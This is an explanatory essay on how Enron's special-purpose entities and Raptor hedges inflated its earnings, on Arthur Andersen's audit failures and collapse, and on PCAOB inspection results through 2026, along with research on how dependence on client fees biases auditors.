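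Enron wanted to hedge its Rhythms shares with a contract under which someone else would bear the loss if their price fell. A bank would have charged a prohibitive amount, if it had agreed at all. Instead, LJM1 set up a special-purpose entity called Swap Sub, which gave Enron the right to sell it the shares at $56 each. To pay for them, Swap Sub had $3.75 million in cash and 1.6 million Enron shares that Enron had provided through LJM1.

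At market prices those Enron shares were worth about $130 million. Enron had restricted their sale for four years, however, which reduced their value to about $80 million. Swap Sub's promise to Enron was a liability of about $104 million. Its equity was therefore

- with the shares at their market price, $3.75 million + $130 million − $104 million = about $30 million;
- with the shares at their restricted value, $3.75 million + $80 million − $104 million = about −$20 million.

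An entity with negative equity can hardly have 3% outside equity at risk. Andersen approved the structure in 1999 and admitted in 2001 that doing so had been a mistake. It did not explain the mistake, but Powers and colleagues saw workpapers in which at least some calculations used the unrestricted price, and they suggest this may have been the cause.

The restatement of November 2001 corrected both Chewco and LJM1.

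| $ million | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income as first reported | 105 | 703 | 893 | 979 |
| Reduction for Chewco and JEDI | 28 | 133 | 153 | 91 |
| Reduction for LJM1 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 8 |
| Debt added | 711 | 561 | 685 | 628 |

The two corrections removed $508 million, or 19%, of the net income Enron had reported over the four years. They excluded the far larger sums Enron had gained from the Raptors.

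### The Raptors: why the hedge transferred no risk

In 2000, Enron and LJM2, a second and bigger partnership that Fastow managed, created four entities known as the Raptors to hedge many of Enron's investments at once.

1. LJM2 invested $30 million in cash, to satisfy the 3% rule.
2. Enron contributed its own shares, and rights to receive more of them, with a market value of $537 million. Raptor I could not sell or hedge them for three years, so Enron valued them at about 35% less, or $350 million, and took a promissory note in return.
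3. Enron paid Raptor I $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50, although they were trading at $68. Raptor I passed $41 million on to LJM2, which had then recovered its $30 million and made $11 million more. On paper the original $30 million was still invested and at risk.
4. Raptor I agreed to pay Enron for any losses on a group of investments and to receive any gains. The contracts covered investments of about $734 million.

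If these investments then lost $100 million, Raptor I would owe Enron $100 million, which it could pay only with the Enron shares that Enron had given it. Enron could report a $100 million loss on the investments and a $100 million gain on the hedge, leaving its profit unchanged. Its shareholders would still be $100 million poorer, because the payment would come out of their own company's shares. In a genuine hedge, a bank or another outsider would pay.

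LJM2 had little exposure to losses on the hedges. The 35% discount gave Raptor I a cushion of $187 million, and LJM2 would have lost nothing until that cushion was gone. LJM2 had also recovered its money by the time the hedging began. Fastow told LJM2's investors in April 2001 that their return did not depend on how the hedges performed.

Some people at Enron understood in May 2000 that Raptor I would change the reported results but leave the risk with Enron. When the finance committee considered it that month, the corporate secretary noted: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility".

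The parties also agreed on many of the Raptor I contracts only in mid-September 2000 but dated them 3 August, the day one of the investments, Avici Systems, reached its highest price ever, $162.50 a share. By mid-September it was trading at about $95. The earlier date allowed Enron to offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already occurred. Andersen required a new calculation of the 3% test for every new transaction, which gave the parties an administrative reason to use a single date, but no reason to choose 3 August.

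Raptor III was even weaker. It was supposed to protect Enron against a fall in the shares of The New Power Company, an electricity supplier Enron had created, but it held almost nothing except rights to shares in the same company. When the price fell, Raptor III owed Enron more and had less to pay with. The shares closed at $27 on their first day of trading in October 2000 and were below $10 by mid-November.

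The other Raptors depended on Enron's own share price, which also fell. By December 2000 Raptors I and III could not cover what they owed. Enron first had the four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days, which let it avoid recording a loss at the end of the year. In March 2001 the shortfall reached $504 million. Enron put more of its own share contracts into the structure and reported a loss of only $36.6 million. In September it closed all four. They owed about $700 million more than they owned, and with a final $35 million payment to LJM2 the loss came to about $710 million before tax. Enron announced this loss in October as $544 million after tax.

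From July 2000 to September 2001 Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, excluding that final charge. Powers and colleagues calculate that it would have reported $429 million without the Raptors. In the last quarter of 2000 Enron reported a profit of $286 million, but without the Raptors it would have reported a loss of $176 million. Andersen audited that quarter as part of the 2000 accounts and gave those accounts a clean opinion.

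### How Enron overstated its equity by $1 billion

Enron also made a simpler error with the Raptors by counting promises to pay for its new shares as ordinary assets. If a company issues $100 of new shares to someone who promises to pay later, it has received no money yet, so it must subtract the unpaid promise from shareholders' equity, which stays the same. Counting the promise as an asset instead raises equity by $100 although nobody has paid anything.

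Enron counted the promises as assets, recording $172 million for shares it sold to Raptor I in April 2000 and $828 million for share contracts it sold to Raptors II and IV in March 2001. This overstated its equity by $1 billion. Closing the Raptors accounted for the other $200 million of the equity reduction that Enron announced in October 2001.

Only the $172 million was in accounts that Andersen had audited. The $828 million was in quarterly reports for 2001, on which an auditor gives limited assurance at most. Enron's accountants told the investigators that Andersen had known about the 2001 entries and approved them, but Andersen apparently disputed this.

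In August 2001, Enron and Andersen discovered a $1 billion error in Enron's earlier accounts. In September, they concluded from what Enron called a qualitative analysis that the error was not material and that Enron need not restate those accounts. Enron included the error in a restatement only in November, when it had to restate anyway because of Chewco and LJM1.

### What Andersen knew and told the board

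Andersen had worried about Enron's accounting for years. In *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a hearing record from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Senator Carl Levin said that Andersen had told the board's audit committee in February 1999 that Enron's accounting practices were high-risk and pushed limits. The exhibits include presentations from May 1999, May 2000 and April 2001 in which Andersen listed high-priority risks in Enron's financial reporting. After these warnings, it is hard to believe that either Andersen or the audit committee thought Enron's accounting was ordinary.

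Shareholders received only the standard clean report, with none of these warnings. In 1895, a court had held the London and General Bank's auditor liable after he warned the directors about the bank's condition but did not give shareholders the same warning. Levin opened the Enron hearing by citing a later precedent, the Continental Vending ruling on fair presentation.

Andersen was also more reassuring about particular deals than about Enron's accounting in general. At the finance committee meeting in May 2000, Enron's chief accounting officer reported that Andersen was "comfortable" with Raptor I. A chart for the meeting listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk and Andersen's review as one of the reasons not to worry about it. The directors relied on Andersen's judgment of the accounting, even though Andersen had warned them that others might object to Enron's practices.

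By then Enron was Andersen's largest client. It paid the firm more than $50 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also served as Enron's internal auditor for two years, so it was partly checking its own work. From 1997 to 2001 Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. About $1.3 million of its fees were for work on the Raptors.

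On 5 February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, about twice the total for 2000, and considered whether so much money would make Andersen look less independent. They decided to keep the client. According to Powers and colleagues, an internal e-mail from that month suggests that Andersen was concerned about how Enron disclosed its dealings with Fastow's partnerships. A week after the e-mail, Andersen's engagement partner told the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the required disclosures and would issue an unqualified opinion.

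An accounting firm should hold such meetings about a risky client, and the partners deserve credit for discussing the fees at all. But the audit committee needed to hear about the firm's reservations before it received the opinion, and the investigators concluded that Andersen had failed to pass them on.

Carl Bass worked in the group of specialists whom Andersen's audit teams consulted on difficult accounting questions. He had objected to some of Enron's accounting, including its dealings with the LJM partnerships. In March 2001 Andersen removed him from the Enron engagement. Levin, apparently referring to Bass, told the hearing that Andersen, at Enron's urging, had reassigned an employee who questioned Enron's practices. Enron, which had a real accounting problem, had therefore been able to influence which specialist its auditor consulted. That same month Enron restructured the Raptors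 to avoid the $504 million loss.

### What Enron hid and what Andersen judged for itself

Andersen's best defence concerns Chewco. Berardino testified that the firm knew in 1997 that a large international financial institution had supplied $11.4 million of Chewco's equity, but not that cash in reserve accounts secured part of it. A memorandum by Thomas Bauer, who worked on Andersen's Enron audit, supports the claim that Enron withheld documents about Chewco. If all $11.4 million had been at risk, Chewco would have met the 3% test or missed it by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

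Other evidence fits this account. When Enron bought out Chewco in March 2001, the contract described a $5.7 million payment only as "breakage costs", and there is some evidence that Enron chose the vague label to avoid Andersen's attention. After Enron showed Andersen the papers for the reserve accounts in late 2001, Andersen concluded that Chewco had failed the test and gave formal notice of "possible illegal acts".

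The defence is incomplete, however, because Andersen's workpapers show that it knew JEDI had distributed $16.6 million to Chewco in 1997 and had traced the payments in JEDI's records. The cash for Barclays came out of that money. The investigators could not tell whether the tracing revealed the reserve accounts, or should have.

Andersen also knew that nearly all of the outside equity came from a bank, so it had good reason to ask what security the bank held. It might well have found out by requesting a confirmation directly from Barclays. Kopper could have refused permission, but that would have been a warning sign. Enron's records show that Andersen billed $80,000 for its review of Chewco in 1997.

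The two sides also disagreed about who had obstructed the investigation. Powers and colleagues wrote that Andersen let them read some workpapers but gave them no copies and did not let them interview the staff who knew about the deals. Andersen (2002) called the charge that it had declined to cooperate "completely false" and said that it had offered to make its people available but that Enron's committee had been unwilling. Neither side was neutral, and the dispute matters most for Chewco, where the investigators lacked the auditors' account of what Enron had told Andersen.

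In the same reply, Andersen conceded an error of judgment over one consolidation, evidently that of LJM1's Swap Sub. This error does not appear to have resulted from anything Enron hid. If the auditors used the wrong share price, they did so even though they could see the sale restriction, which was part of the deal.

Andersen had even less excuse with the Raptors. The documents for Raptor I omitted one important point, the understanding that no hedging would begin until LJM2 had its money back, so Enron may have concealed it from Andersen. But Andersen's accountants advised on the Raptors from their creation to their closure. They could see that Enron's own shares backed the hedges and that LJM2 had received more than it had invested. Based on documents and the recollections of people involved, the investigators had no doubt that Andersen could have understood every critical feature.

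Andersen had helped Enron profit from its own share price before. JEDI owned 12 million Enron shares, and a company generally may not count a rise in the price of its own shares as income. Enron and Andersen nevertheless developed a formula, apparently in 1996, under which Enron reported part of the increase as profit. In the first quarter of 2000 alone, this came to $126 million. When the shares fell in early 2001, Enron did not report its $90 million part of the loss. Enron's accountants said Andersen had told them that because Enron was no longer recording increases, it should not record decreases either.

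The most troubling case is the 45-day guarantee that allowed Enron to avoid recording a loss on the Raptors at the end of 2000. Andersen accepted the guarantee, and its local audit team wrote in a memorandum dated 28 December 2000 that it had consulted two partners in the Chicago office. Andersen's files also contain an amended version, dated 12 October 2001, according to which the two partners had advised that the guarantee was not permissible. If the amended version is correct, the team went against the firm's own experts and left this out of the audit file; otherwise, somebody rewrote the file to protect those experts. The amendment came four days before Enron announced its losses. Later that month, Andersen's staff began destroying Enron documents, for which the US government prosecuted the firm.

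## Andersen's collapse and the move to inspected auditors, from 2001

Arthur Andersen had 28,000 US employees before the Enron scandal and fewer than 3,000 by the end of August 2002, most of whom were winding up the firm's affairs. The firm collapsed after a criminal charge over the destruction of documents. The jury did not have to decide whether the Enron audits had been sound.

### The shredding and the prosecution

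*Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes how Andersen came to destroy its Enron documents. The SEC told Enron on 17 October 2001 that it had opened an inquiry, and Enron told Andersen two days later. On 20 October, senior Andersen partners decided on an emergency call that the auditors should gather documents to help Enron reply. On 23 October, Andersen's Enron team in Houston began destroying documents wholesale. The team continued until 9 November, the day after the SEC's subpoena arrived, when the lead partner's secretary e-mailed staff to stop. Andersen disclosed the shredding publicly on 10 January 2002.

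Andersen's policy was to keep the final audit file and throw away drafts and notes, but to destroy nothing once someone threatened a lawsuit. On 12 October Nancy Temple, one of the firm's lawyers, had suggested reminding the Enron team of this policy. Much of the trial was about whether she meant this as a routine reminder or as a hint to shred documents.

In June 2001 the SEC suspended the partner who devised the policy, citing improper professional conduct in the audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company. Andersen had already promoted him to a job that included limiting the firm's exposure to lawsuits. The SEC found that Andersen had knowingly or recklessly issued false audit reports on Waste Management from 1992 to 1997. Andersen paid a $7 million fine and accepted an injunction without admitting wrongdoing. It also paid $110 million to settle with shareholders of Sunbeam,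 another client. Brickey sees this record as one reason prosecutors charged the whole firm and not only the people who shredded documents.

Andersen proposed a deal in which the government would hold off on charges if the firm reformed. The talks failed, partly because a felony conviction would bar Andersen from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver, and the SEC would not promise one. The Justice Department indicted the firm on 14 March 2002 for obstructing justice, and a jury convicted it in June after a six-week trial. Some jurors told reporters they had relied less on the shredding than on an e-mail in which Temple asked the lead partner to alter a memo about Enron's earnings announcement.

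In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong instructions. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. The judge had told the jury that it could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The Court held that the crime requires consciousness of wrongdoing. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the Court also required a link between the destruction and a particular proceeding.

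The Enron audits were not before the court, so the ruling did not clear them, and the justices did not find that Andersen had acted innocently. The government could have tried the firm again, but little of it remained, and prosecutors dropped the case. Congress had already passed a law in 2002 that made it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

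### Did Andersen lose its clients because of its reputation?

Many economists expect reputation to discipline auditors without much help from regulators, because an audit firm's reputation should be worth far more to it than any single client. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in fees in 2000, just over half of 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2001. The firm as a whole therefore had strong reason to give up Enron rather than risk its reputation, but the partners in Houston had less reason because their careers depended on Enron.

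*Shredded Reputation* (Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich, 2002) examined whether Andersen's reputation affected the share prices of its other clients. If investors had trusted those companies' accounts because Andersen signed them, the shares should have fallen when Andersen was disgraced. The study measured abnormal returns, the part of a share price change not explained by the whole market's movement, for nearly 300 large clients. In the three days after Andersen admitted the shredding, these shares lost about 2%, and clients of the Houston office lost more.

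Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree (2008), in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*, thought that other news could explain the fall in the share prices of Andersen's clients. Andersen, especially its Houston office, audited many energy companies. Suppose that energy shares fall by 5% for reasons unrelated to auditors, and that energy companies make up 25% of Andersen's clients but only 5% of its competitors' clients. That alone would lower the share prices of Andersen's clients by 1.25% on average, and those of its competitors' clients by 0.25%. When Nelson and her colleagues compared Andersen's clients with similar companies that other large firms audited, they found little sign that having Andersen as an auditor had a separate effect on share prices.

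The critique considerably weakens the evidence from share prices, but it doesn't prove that investors were indifferent. A real effect of half a percent could be lost in the noise of three days' trading.

*Who Cares About Auditor Reputation?* (Jan Barton, 2005) found that about 95% of the Andersen clients in its sample changed auditors only after the firm's indictment. Those that left sooner tended to be more visible companies, with more analyst and press coverage and more institutional shareholders, so reputation mattered to some clients. But most clients stayed through the Waste Management and Sunbeam scandals, Enron's bankruptcy and the news of the shredding, and left when they faced the prospect of an auditor that could not legally sign their accounts.

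They may also have had no strong reason to think Andersen worse than its competitors. In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey (2004) compared how often about 1,000 large companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After allowing for size, industry and region, they found no significant difference between Andersen's clients and those of the other large firms.

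Restatements are an imperfect measure because they include only errors that someone discovered. The period also ended before WorldCom, another Andersen client, announced in June 2002 that it had misstated about $3.8 billion of expenses. Still, if Andersen's audits were about average, a reputation for quality did not distinguish good auditors from bad ones, and the other large firms' audits deserved as much scrutiny as Andersen's.

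### What Congress changed in 2002

Until then the American profession had largely supervised itself, with the big firms reviewing one another's work. Andersen passed its last such review, which Deloitte conducted. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after WorldCom's announcement. The act changed the audits of listed companies in six main ways.

- The PCAOB replaced this self-regulation, under the SEC's oversight, and can punish firms that break its rules. Fees from public companies and brokers pay for it, so it does not depend on the firms it inspects for its budget.
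- An auditor may no longer sell certain services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems, valuations and internal auditing. Tax advice remains legal if the audit committee approves it in advance.
- Only independent directors may sit on the audit committee, which took over responsibility for the auditor.
- The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over to someone else after five years. The firm itself may stay indefinitely.
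- The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the accounts personally. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully 20 years.
- Management must report each year on whether the company's internal controls over its accounts work, and the auditor must give a separate opinion on them. Congress exempted smaller companies from the auditor's opinion in 2010.

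These rules might not have stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. The ban on internal auditing would have ended one conflict of interest, because Andersen had done that work for Enron. The rotation rule would have come too late, because David Duncan became the lead partner on Enron in 1997 and could have stayed for five years, until about the time the company failed. Enron already had an audit committee, which had heard Andersen's warnings about aggressive accounting and had not acted on them.

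Inspection was a bigger change. Before 2002, an Andersen partner could expect nobody outside the profession to read his working papers unless the client collapsed. Afterward, a government-backed inspector might ask a partner why he had let a $51 million error stand or accepted a 45-day guarantee.

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and other firms at least once every three years. Its annual inspections cover six large firms with global networks and some mid-sized ones. The six include the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the US stock market by value.

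Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they see a heightened risk of material misstatement, and some at random, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on EY. They examine a few areas of each audit, often revenue or inventory, by reading the working papers and questioning the audit team, but do not redo the audit. If they think the work fell short, they tell the firm in writing. The firm later receives a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to object.

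Part I.A of the published report lists audits in which the firm signed an opinion on the accounts or on the company's internal controls without enough appropriate evidence. Part I.B covers other breaches of the rules, and Part I.C covers independence. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, which the PCAOB must keep secret for 12 months and may publish only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. In March 2026, for example, the PCAOB released further portions of an earlier inspection report under this rule.

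A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor lacked an adequate basis for the opinion, though the accounts may still be right. For example, an auditor who takes the finance director's word for a bank balance has too little evidence, even if the money is there. CAQ stresses this distinction in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) and counts one restatement among the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025.

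CAQ represents the firms, and that figure is less reassuring than it seems, because an error may remain in the accounts unnoticed when an auditor has not gathered the evidence. Daniel Aobdia (2019), in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, used confidential inspection data and found that deficient audits were associated with more restatements, which suggests that deficiencies and errors go together.

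### Deficiency rates from 2020 to 2025

Among inspected Big Four audits, 12% had a Part I.A deficiency in 2020 and 16% had one in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The rate rose to 26% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives later figures for each large firm. The rates for all inspected firms come from the PCAOB, and the 2025 rate for the six firms together is calculated from their individual results.

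| Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Six largest firms together | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |

Smaller firms do much worse. In 2024, inspectors found deficiencies in 52% of the audits they reviewed at eight mid-sized firms outside the global networks, and in 61% at the small independent firms they visit every three years.

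These percentages do not describe a firm's audits as a whole. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky. It gathers too little evidence in 20% of the risky ones and 5% of the rest, so its true deficiency rate is 8%. If inspectors review 50 risky audits and 14 chosen at random, they can expect to find about 11 deficient ones and will publish a rate of about 17%. If they review 33 risky audits and 31 chosen at random the next year, the published rate will fall to about 14%, even though the firm has not improved.

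The samples are also small. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, so a deficiency rate of 5% means three deficient audits. Even if all 64 had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. One year of results is not enough to conclude that Deloitte, with three deficient audits, is better than PwC, with six.

### Does inspection improve audits?

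A falling deficiency rate could mean that firms audit better, or only that they have learned what inspectors look for. Researchers have therefore sought measures of audit quality that do not come from inspectors.

Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some countries, including China, refused for years to let American inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in internal controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

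This is probably the best evidence that the prospect of inspection changes what auditors do, but it has two weaknesses. First, countries that admit foreign inspectors and countries that refuse them may differ in other ways that affect audits, such as how strictly they enforce their own laws. Second, two of the three measures count warnings, and an auditor who fears inspection may issue more warnings, including unnecessary ones.

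Inspection also seems to have driven out some poor auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small firms that stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Judged by peer reviews and inspection reports, these firms were worse auditors than the small firms that stayed.

KPMG had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspector, Brian Sweet, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Over the next two years a PCAOB employee passed on further lists. Senior KPMG partners used the lists to have staff review the selected audits and improve the files before inspectors arrived. KPMG reported the matter and dismissed those involved in 2017. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over the leak and over cheating by its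 auditors on internal training exams.

The partners probably would not have taken such a risk if inspection results did not matter to the firm. But the leak shows that a good result is poor evidence of audit quality when the firm knows which files to prepare. An inspection works as a test of all a firm's audits only if any risky audit might be chosen and the partner cannot tell in advance which. The inspectors who moved to the firm they had inspected faced the same conflict of interest as an auditor whose client might one day offer them a job.

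### Why the 2025 results are in dispute

The Big Four's rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year while the PCAOB was under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. Erica Williams, the chair who had pressed the firms to lower their rates, left that July. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chairman, along with three other new members. Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026) notes that Logothetis had spent forty years at EY.

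George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, questions the Big Four's improved inspection results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He puts the odds that chance alone produced the improvement at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB dated all four reports on the same day in 2025, but over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, though he admits he is speculating. The PCAOB could hardly settle the question, because the law keeps draft reports secret, but a company's audit committee can ask its auditor what changed between the draft and the final version.

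The timing counts against part of his theory. George Botic, then acting chair, said in September 2025 that early results showed fewer deficiencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). A week later EY forecast a deficiency rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). Both statements came months before Logothetis took office, so the new board is unlikely to have removed most of EY's findings. Inspectors could still have been more lenient in 2025, when their agency had nearly been abolished. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

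The 8% rate is also less surprising when compared with 12% in 2020 than with 26% in 2022, the year Kramer starts his comparison. But regulators abroad have not seen a similar improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey of national regulators covering the six largest global networks. The share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025. The regulators don't all count findings in the same way, so the comparison is rough. Some of the American improvement is probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

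### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB has less money and is bringing fewer cases. The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and roughly halved the board members' pay (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). The board has adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval as of November (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). The board disciplined auditors in 37 cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). Most of the 37 cases dated from before Williams left.

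Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control, which covers how it trains and assigns staff, handles disagreements and catches its own mistakes. This would build on a new standard, QC 1000, which requires firms to evaluate their systems every year and report the result to the PCAOB. The board had already delayed the standard by a year, to 15 December 2026. In September the PCAOB (2026) relaxed several of its requirements, and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November. The largest firms will no longer need an outsider to review their evaluation. A firm that finds a deficient audit will have to look for the same problem elsewhere only if the deficiency left, or could have left, an opinion unsupported or wrong.

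Inspectors have good reason to look at a firm's whole system, because reading a few files on inventory might miss a problem that affects many clients. Asking how Andersen settled disagreements like the one with Carl Bass over Enron might have revealed such a problem.

Andersen's system looked respectable on paper. It had specialists, reviewing partners, a meeting about whether to keep risky clients, and a written policy on documents. Its failures became visible only when someone compared the firm's rules with what its partners had done for a particular client. Inspectors who review fewer audit files will make that comparison less often.

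## What happens when the audited company pays the auditor

An audit partner depends on fees from the company that wants a clean opinion, and that company can hire another firm next year. Inspectors can punish a partner who gives in to a client. Economists and psychologists have different explanations for how this dependence might distort an opinion, and they disagree about whether the threat of punishment is enough to prevent it.

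### One client's fees against everyone else's

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, made the economic argument in two 1981 papers. One of them, *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), defines audit quality as the chance that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. The main risk from commercial pressure is that the auditor discovers a breach but doesn't report it.

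*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises her reasoning. The first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the team has to learn the business. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid below cost for the first year and expect to recover the loss from later fees. Accountants call this low-balling. If the client leaves early, the firm loses those later fees.

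Suppose that an audit costs $1.6 million in the first year and $1 million in each of the next five. The auditor wins the client with a bid of $0.6 million and then charges $1.2 million a year. Over six years the fees and the costs both come to $6.6 million. After the first year, however, the auditor is $1 million behind and will recover the money only if the client stays. (The client does not switch every year to get a cheap first audit, because explaining its business to a new team would cost it about as much as it saved.)

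The client now threatens to leave unless the auditor accepts a false profit figure. Refusing means losing the $1 million, while accepting carries a 5% chance of being found out and losing every client. If each of the other clients is also worth $1 million in future profit, their number determines which choice has the larger expected loss.

| Other clients | Expected benefit of yielding | Expected loss of other clients | Net |
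|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $950,000 | $450,000 | +$500,000 |
| 19 | $950,000 | $950,000 | 0 |
| 99 | $950,000 | $4,950,000 | −$4,000,000 |

An auditor caught cheating for one client stands to lose fees from its other clients, which gives it a reason to stay honest. DeAngelo concluded that large firms should be more independent than small ones because they have more fees to lose.

The result depends heavily on how many clients would leave after a scandal. If only a tenth would leave, the auditor needs 190 other clients rather than 19 before yielding to one client stops being profitable. Most of Andersen's clients stayed until the government indicted it, so a tenth may be the more realistic assumption.

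Simunic and Stein also objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fell as they learned about a client, and that the connection between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a breach was vague. A firm with a lot to lose has a good reason to report what it finds, but this does not make it better at finding breaches. If investors believed DeAngelo, they might also value a large firm's opinion more, and companies might pay more for it. The early evidence on fees was mixed. A study of 397 American audits found no significant premium for the eight largest firms, while a study of 136 Australian companies found one.

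Later evidence suggests that clients are worth keeping. Gerakos and Syverson (2013), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, found that American listed companies rehired their auditor about 95% of the time between 2008 and 2010. At that rate, the average relationship would last about 20 years.

### Why an office may be weaker than its firm

Andersen's Houston partners had more reason than the firm as a whole to keep Enron happy. In the same example, a firm with 1,000 clients would expect to lose about $49 million by yielding, but partners who care only about their own office's ten clients would gain by it (first row of the table).

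*Does Size Matter* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) compared how much the largest audit firms and their individual offices depended on single clients, using 6,747 American companies that these firms audited in 1996. Even a firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies the firm audited. Within a single office, the average client accounted for about 8%. The 499 offices had between 1 and 139 listed clients each, so some depended on a single client for all their listed-company work.

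Reynolds and Francis tested whether audit offices were more lenient with their most important clients. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or cash, auditors had warned that 224 might not survive. An office was more likely to give this warning to its more important clients, after allowing for their financial condition. These clients also had smaller accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash, which suggests that their managers had less room to adjust results. Reynolds and Francis think the offices were protecting themselves, since a failed audit of a large company brings more bad publicity and bigger lawsuits.

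This is good evidence that offices don't routinely give in to big clients, but weaker evidence about the rare cases that matter most. A few offices could have made the same mistakes Andersen made with Enron without much affecting an average over thousands of companies. The study also assumes that auditors are objective with their small clients, so it could not detect a bias that affected all clients equally.

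Francis sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000 as evidence against a proposed ban on consulting for audit clients. He acknowledged that the paper was not about consulting, but argued that dependence on fees was part of the case for the ban.

### Bias without corruption

In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows the figure is false and decides whether to accept it. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein blamed bias rather than corruption. They argued that auditors cannot impartially judge the companies that hire, pay and sometimes fire them, however hard they try. People tend to accept evidence for the conclusion they want and look for flaws in evidence against it, and accounting rules leave auditors plenty of discretion to do this. An auditor could sincerely be convinced by reasoning such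 as Andersen's use of "normalised" earnings to call Enron's errors immaterial.

If they are right, heavier penalties will not help much, because auditors who believe their own opinions do not think they have done anything wrong. Martin, summarising a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports that they also doubted the value of disclosing conflicts of interest. Investors do not know how much to discount a conflicted auditor's opinion, and disclosing the conflict may make the auditor more biased.

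Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors at a Big Four firm, all of whom had recently come from Andersen. Each auditor read five invented cases in which a company proposed a debatable way to account for items such as revenue or research costs. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for a potential outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

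The difference was small, less than half a case out of five, but it appeared even though no real client or money was involved and the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". But the two groups had slightly different jobs. Someone advising an investor has good reason to be cautious, so some of the difference may reflect sensible caution rather than bias. When the auditors gave their own preferred figures instead of approving the company's, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

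Two further experiments tested whether members of the public knew they were biased. In each, 112 participants played buyers, sellers and their agents in negotiations over a fictional company that experts had valued at $14 million. After advising their side, the agents privately wrote down what they thought the company was really worth, and earned a bonus if they came close to the experts' figure.

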